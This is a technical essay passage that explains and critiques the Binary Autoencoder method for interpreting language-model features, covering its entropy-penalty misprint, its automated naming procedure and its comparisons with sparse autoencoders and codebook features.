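Researchers who study language models also turn vectors into bits, but to interpret the vectors rather than to store or search them. Their codes have thousands of bits, far more than Iacus and Qi's 16, and most of these bits should rarely change. The most direct example is the Binary Autoencoder, which grew out of work on sparse autoencoders. The features of sparse autoencoders are harder to interpret because each one varies in strength.

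### Features with strengths

At each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has a vector of numbers, its hidden state. A single number in this vector usually responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder therefore translates the hidden state $x$ into a much longer list of features $f$ and back again:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

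ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder multiplies each active feature's learned vector by the feature's strength and adds the results. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength, and the penalty turns most features off. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two alternatives to the penalty, keeping only the k strongest features (Top-k) or setting every feature below a learned threshold to zero.

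*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben et al., 2024) reports that features learned by sparse autoencoders get better automatic interpretability scores than directions found by other methods. But the loss doesn't reward interpretability, as *An intuitive explanation of sparse autoencoders* points out. Researchers hope that sparsity will produce readable features as a side effect, much as readable bits would be a side effect of training a binary code to preserve distances.

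Activation strengths make it harder to say what a feature means. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), showing that a feature is active exactly when a concept is present isn't enough. One also has to explain why the feature is as strongly active as it is, or show that the strength doesn't matter.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature from the small language model SmolLM2-135M. In the top 70% of its activation range, the feature is active inside explanatory comments in Python programs. At lower strengths, it is active in many kinds of non-code text. A name based on the strongest examples would miss these weaker activations, which later layers might still use. The soft concept values that leak class information pose the same problem. Rounding every activation to 0 or 1 removes this problem,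 though the information may end up somewhere else.

### How the Binary Autoencoder works

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, build the rounding into training:

1. A matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ turns the hidden state $h_0$ into a list of scores four times as long. For Llama 3.2-1B, 2,048 numbers become 8,192 scores.
2. A step function turns each score into a bit, 1 if the score is at least zero and 0 otherwise.
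3. A second matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ rebuilds the hidden state by adding a constant vector and one learned vector for every bit that is on.
4. Training lowers the reconstruction error plus two penalties, which it computes over a batch of 512 hidden states.

With $h_B$ for the bits, $\hat h_0$ for the rebuilt hidden state and $\bar h_B$ for the share of the batch in which each bit is on, the loss is

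$$L=\frac1n\sum\lVert h_0-\hat h_0\rVert_2+\alpha_e\,H[\bar h_B]+\alpha_c\sum_{i\neq j}\lvert\operatorname{cov}(h_B)_{ij}\rvert.$$

The entropy term $H$ is small when each bit nearly always has the same value. The last term penalises pairs of bits that vary together. Both weights are $10^{-7}$ by default.

Because a step function has no slope that training can use, Cho and colleagues substitute the slope of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve. This slope is 0.25 at the threshold of zero but 0.007 at a score of 5, so training mostly changes bits whose scores are close to zero.

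The penalties apply to a whole batch, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder limits the number of active features for each token separately. Cho and colleagues wanted to reduce two kinds of features that the per-token limit permits: "dense" features, which are active for a large share of all tokens, and "dead" features, which are never active.

The covariance penalty probably favours rare bits too, even when the bits are independent. In a batch of 512, most pairs covary slightly by chance, and 8,192 bits form 67 million ordered pairs. If all bits were independent, these chance covariances would add about 0.06 to the loss with each bit on half the time, but only about 0.001 with each on 1 percent of the time. This difference is larger than the reconstruction error late in training, which is between 0.001 and 0.01.

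### The missing half of the entropy formula

The paper prints the entropy of the bits as

$$H[x]=-\sum_i x_i\log_2 x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the share of the batch for which bit $i$ is on. This is only half of the entropy of a yes/no variable, which also includes $-(1-x_i)\log_2(1-x_i)$. The appendix refers back to the printed formula, and the team's Japanese conference paper, *二値化スパースオートエンコーダ* (趙, 楊 and colleagues, 2026), repeats it. The English paper promises the source code only once a venue has accepted it.

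The two formulas would lead to different bits:

| Share of items with the bit on | Printed formula | Full entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.29 |

The full entropy penalizes a bit that is rarely on as much as one that is rarely off, but the printed formula penalizes the first three times as much as the second. The printed penalty is highest for a bit that is on 37 percent of the time, so it would push any bit above that rate towards being always on. Many features would then be represented by a bit switching off.

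A test on artificial data suggests that Cho and colleagues used the full entropy and that the printed formula is a misprint. They chose $r$ perpendicular directions, flipped a fair coin for each, and added up the directions whose coins came up heads. They made 65,536 vectors this way for each of several values of $r$, up to 512. The $r$ flips contain $r$ bits of information, and the entropy computed from the trained autoencoder's bits matched $r$ closely, whatever the width of the autoencoder. If each coin has its own bit, the full formula gives $r$ and the printed one gives $r/2$. The printed formula could give $r$ only if the code stored the flips redundantly, for example each one twice, which both penalties discourage.

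When Cho and colleagues switched the penalties off, the computed entropy was clearly higher, though still fairly close to $r$.

The same data could show whether the autoencoder finds the individual coins, because its decoder only adds vectors. If the code uses $r$ independent fair bits and rebuilds every vector exactly, no coin can depend on two bits, since adding their contributions would sometimes give a value other than 0 or 1. Each bit must therefore copy one coin or its opposite. Balanced hash codes don't guarantee this, because any rearrangement of their profiles is equally balanced and independent. However, the published test compares only the totals, and real hidden states may not be sums of on/off parts.

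For Llama 3.2-1B, the entropies of the individual bits added up to less than 700 bits at every layer and position tested. That is an average of at most 0.085 for each of the 8,192 bits, the entropy of a bit that takes its rarer value about 1 percent of the time. The sum overstates the information in the code if the bits depend on each other.

### How a language model names the bits

With thousands of bits, Cho and colleagues had a language model do the naming. Their procedure, ComSem, needs to know which features are most active for a token, but a bit has no strength. They therefore score each bit by how unusual its value is:

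$$\beta=\log_2\lvert h_B-\bar h_B\rvert.$$

For a bit that is on for 2 percent of tokens, $\beta$ is −0.03 when the bit is on and −5.6 when it is off. For a bit that is on for 98 percent of tokens, these values are reversed, so the feature counts as active when the bit is off. A name from ComSem describes the tokens with the rarer value, whichever that is. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

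1. For each token in a sample from a collection of novels, record the ten features with the highest $\beta$.
2. For each feature with enough recorded tokens, show five of them in their sentences to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini and ask for a short phrase that describes what they have in common.
3. Show the model up to eight other recorded tokens, one at a time, and ask whether the phrase fits. The feature's score is the share of yes answers.

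Two features with perfect scores got the names "body part nouns" and "modal auxiliary verbs expressing ability or possibility". But a feature counts as interpretable if its score is above zero, which takes only one yes.

ComSem also never checks inactive tokens. If "body part nouns" fits every recorded token, the score is 1 even if the bit stays off for most body parts. The test of readability needs to count both active tokens that don't fit the description and inactive tokens that do. Other automatic scores do include inactive text. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) uses a score in which a judge has to predict which new passages activate the feature.

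Testing descriptions on text where the feature is inactive can lower their scores a good deal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well descriptions separate a feature's active contexts from random inactive ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. For the 100 most important features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder on Pythia-1.4B, the average score was 0.55 when Qwen wrote the descriptions and Mistral judged them, and 0.67 with the roles reversed.

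A bit with a low ComSem score may still be readable. Feature 5949 responded to the fragment "em" in "trembled" and in "lem me guess". GPT-4.1 called it "tokens related to trembling or shaking actions", and it scored 0. "Fragments ending in em" would have been simple and correct, but language models often handle spelling badly, and ComSem's instructions discourage names that aren't about meaning.

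### More features, but lower scores

The table compares the Binary Autoencoder with several alternatives at two layers of Llama 3.2-1B, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. A feature counts as active if it has enough recorded tokens to be named. The gated version sets every strength below 0.5 to zero. The rescaled version gives all the standard autoencoder's features the same average and spread before choosing the top ten. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of the next part of the model.

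| Method | Layer 5: active | Interpretable | Mean score | Layer 14: active | Interpretable | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 1,922 | 1,251 | 0.294 | 2,528 | 1,600 | 0.217 |
| Standard, rescaled | 567 | 367 | 0.269 | 3,962 | 2,661 | 0.274 |
| Top-k | 3,531 | 2,763 | 0.445 | 2,702 | 2,004 | 0.418 |
| Gated | 17 | 6 | 0.294 | 2,948 | 2,250 | 0.435 |
| Transcoder | 335 | 195 | 0.238 | 3,401 | 2,166 | 0.267 |
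| Binary Autoencoder | 3,012 | 2,449 | 0.439 | 6,120 | 3,971 | 0.323 |

The Binary Autoencoder had the most active features and the most interpretable features at layers 9, 11 and 14, and at layer 20 of the larger Llama 3.2-3B. Top-k had more of both at layer 5, and it had the higher mean score in all five comparisons.

Cho and colleagues explain the lower scores by saying that their method also finds complex features that are hard to put into words. To support this, they drop its lowest-scoring features. At layer 11, the remaining 3,500 average 0.574, compared with 0.452 for Top-k. But the Top-k average includes features that scored zero. Without them, Top-k would have 2,684 features averaging 0.575. The Binary Autoencoder still finds about 800 more features of similar quality at that layer, a smaller advantage than the first comparison suggests.

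The counts need some caution because every method gets the same ten places per token, so the number of active features partly reflects how evenly a method fills them. Poor settings may also have hurt the baselines. The gated version has 17 active features at layer 5, probably because it uses the same cutoff of 0.5 at every layer.

Some of the extra features may also be pieces of one attribute. Cho and colleagues suggest that their method splits continuous properties, such as colour values, into several bits. They think this may be why it finds more features in later layers.

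Their evidence against dense features is weaker than it looks. If a feature is active only when its bit has the rarer value, it can't be active for more than half of all tokens. A bit that is on half the time has a $\beta$ of −1 whatever its value, so it seldom ranks in the top ten, and ComSem would rarely name it.

Cho and colleagues also tested the features on labelling film reviews as positive or negative, which a language model does better when the prompt contains solved examples. They averaged each bit over 512 prompts with eight examples each and over 512 prompts with none, and took the difference. They kept the 256 largest differences, decoded them into a vector, and added it to the hidden state at layer 11 for prompts without examples. This vector raised accuracy more than the vectors from the other autoencoders did. The bits together therefore capture something the model uses, but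 the result can't show what any one bit does, because the intervention changes 256 features at once, by fractional amounts.

### What rounding to one bit loses

Cho and colleagues find no significant difference in reconstruction error between their Binary Autoencoder and the alternatives. This is roughly right for Top-k, although the Binary Autoencoder's error was 1.25 to 2 times as high in every comparison. The standard sparse autoencoder had far lower error at some layers, such as layer 14, where its error was 0.00003 and the Binary Autoencoder's was 0.04. However, its sparsity penalty was so weak that it may have used many features at once.

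Another experiment gives a better idea of the loss. Cho and colleagues compressed hidden states by storing only the positions of bits with an unusual value. This preserves the whole code, because every other bit has its usual value. The average cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original hidden states, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, was 0.68 at layer 5 (an angle of about 47 degrees) and 0.82 at layer 14. With penalties a hundred times weaker, the averages rose to 0.75 and 0.86.

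Combining bits recovers some of the lost precision. The extended version reads each group of $C$ bits as a binary number and scales it to lie between 0 and 1:

$$h_R=\frac{1}{2^C-1}\sum_{j=0}^{C-1}2^j b_j.$$

Two bits can then represent the strengths 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The number of combined features stays at 8,192, so two bits per feature makes 16,384 bits. The table shows the results at layer 11, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

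| Bits per feature | Reconstruction error | Active | Interpretable | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 5,464 | 3,882 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.0077 | 4,195 | 2,951 | 0.371 |
| 3 | 0.0070 | 3,023 | 2,170 | 0.391 |
| 4 | 0.0066 | 2,841 | 2,029 | 0.376 |

With two bits, the error is close to Top-k's (0.008), and there are still more interpretable features than Top-k's 2,540. With three or four bits, there are fewer.

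The names now describe the strengths that the bits encode together, rather than individual bits. In a two-bit feature, the lower bit is on at strengths 1/3 and 1 but off at 0 and 2/3. This pattern resembles the stripes that Spectral Hashing produces along a single component, and people would struggle to name the lower bit alone.

### Other ways to discard strengths

An earlier approach changes the language model itself to use on/off units. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, replace a layer's output with the sum of the k vectors most similar to it from a learned list called a codebook. Each vector is either included at full strength or left out. The researchers then continue training the whole model so that it learns to work with this restriction.

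They first tested this on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 states. The model's layers had only 128 neurons each, too few to give each combination of state and digit its own neuron. Single codebook entries identified states with an average precision of 97.1 percent, compared with 70.5 percent for the best neuron at the same recall. Replacing one state's entry with another's made the model continue as if it were in the second state. Few studies of hash bits or binary features directly test whether the model uses them.

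The model with these clear entries was restricted to one active entry at a time (k = 1). It produced valid transitions only 64 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for the original model. With 128 active entries, the rate rose to 96 percent. When k = 1, each entry also represents a complete state of the layer, so it is more like a readable profile than a readable bit.

The restriction also reduced accuracy on ordinary text. A model with 410 million parameters predicted the next token correctly 50.5 percent of the time before the change and 46.7 percent with eight entries per attention head, which is about the accuracy of an unrestricted model with 160 million parameters. Tamkin and colleagues could still steer the restricted model towards a topic, such as dragons, by switching on the right entries.

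Quirke and colleagues kept the language model fixed and changed the sparse autoencoder so that each feature selected by Top-k is set to 1. They did the same with transcoders and had a language model judge whether highlighted tokens fitted each feature's description, this time including examples where the feature was inactive. On SmolLM2-135M, binary features scored at least as well as ordinary ones when every feature counted equally, but often scored worse when features were weighted by how often they were active.

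The reason was a new group of features that were active very often. In one layer, the most frequent binary feature was active for more than half of all tokens and had no visible meaning, while no ordinary feature was active for more than a tenth. Quirke and colleagues suspect that information once carried by weak activation strengths had moved into these features. Binary features did better on both measures in the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, but that result came from a single training run, and the researchers don't recommend binary features for most purposes. The Binary Autoencoder's entropy penalty discourages bits that are active this often, so some of the same information may be missing from its reconstructions instead.

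One of their best binary features also shows the limits of automatic scores. It scored perfectly as a feature for "search" and related words, but it stayed off for some occurrences of "search". Random inactive examples rarely include such cases, so the judge's test included none.

Researchers can also threshold the features of a sparse autoencoder after training it. Quirke and colleagues describe a text classifier by Gallifant and colleagues that keeps the strongest features of each token, adds them up over the text, and sets every total above 1 to 1. A feature with a strength of 1.2 on one token then gets the same value as a feature with a strength of 0.1 on each of a dozen tokens. Rounding after training can reduce accuracy, as when HypotheSAEs lost more than 12 points of topic accuracy.

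Some understandable units don't suit a yes/no format. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes a unit with three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a list within a list. Other units have values that grow steadily through the text, which lets the model pay more attention to recent tokens. In the same paper, models with fewer non-zero weights had simpler circuits but were less robust to replacing each unit's output with a step function.

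Restricting a network's weights to two or three values doesn't by itself make the network readable. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformer Networks* examined such networks after they had learned a simple arithmetic task and found that they used much the same algorithms as full-precision networks.

### What carries over from hashing

| | Typical retrieval code | Binary Autoencoder |
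|---|---|---|
| Length | Shorter than the input vector | Four times as long |
| Frequency of a bit | On for about half of the items | Usually far from half |
| What training preserves | Similarity between items | The hidden state itself |
| Correlated bits | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Main use | Comparing whole codes | Reading single bits |

The difference in frequency matters most for readability. A bit that is on for 1 percent of tokens can exactly match an attribute of that prevalence, while a balanced bit could reach a phi of only 0.10 with it. Common attributes are now harder to capture, because training penalizes entropy. A bit that is on half the time has 12 times the entropy of one that is on 1 percent of the time, so training will include it only if it greatly improves reconstruction.

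The entropy penalty also makes training favour some sets of bits over others. If two independent bits are each on 1 percent of the time, their XOR has 1.7 times the entropy of either, so replacing one of them with the XOR would increase the penalty. If the hidden states have rare, independent parts, this makes those parts easier to recover, as in Barlow's minimum entropy principle.

A longer code also helps. With 8,192 bits, a feature can have its own bit, as in the long question-based codes, while each of ISBC's 16 bits probably has to serve many purposes. But the Binary Autoencoder also adds up one fixed vector per bit, so a single bit could still serve many purposes. It would be useful to check whether a bit means the same thing in different contexts.

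The covariance penalty still discourages bits from encoding attributes that often occur together, but it weakens as bits become rarer. Two identical bits have a covariance of 0.25 if they are on half the time, but only about 0.01 if they are on 1 percent of the time. Overlapping rare attributes and near-copies of the same feature can therefore survive more easily than in a balanced, uncorrelated hash code.

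The same testing methods apply almost unchanged. Raw agreement is even more misleading when features are rare. Near misses, comparisons with random directions, and retraining matter just as much, though Cho and colleagues don't report retraining. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that ordinary sparse autoencoders can perform well before their individual features become reproducible, and that reproducibility keeps improving with more training data. Two Binary Autoencoders could likewise have the same entropy and reconstruction error but different bits. Matching their bits over the same tokens would show how many of the named bits appear in both.
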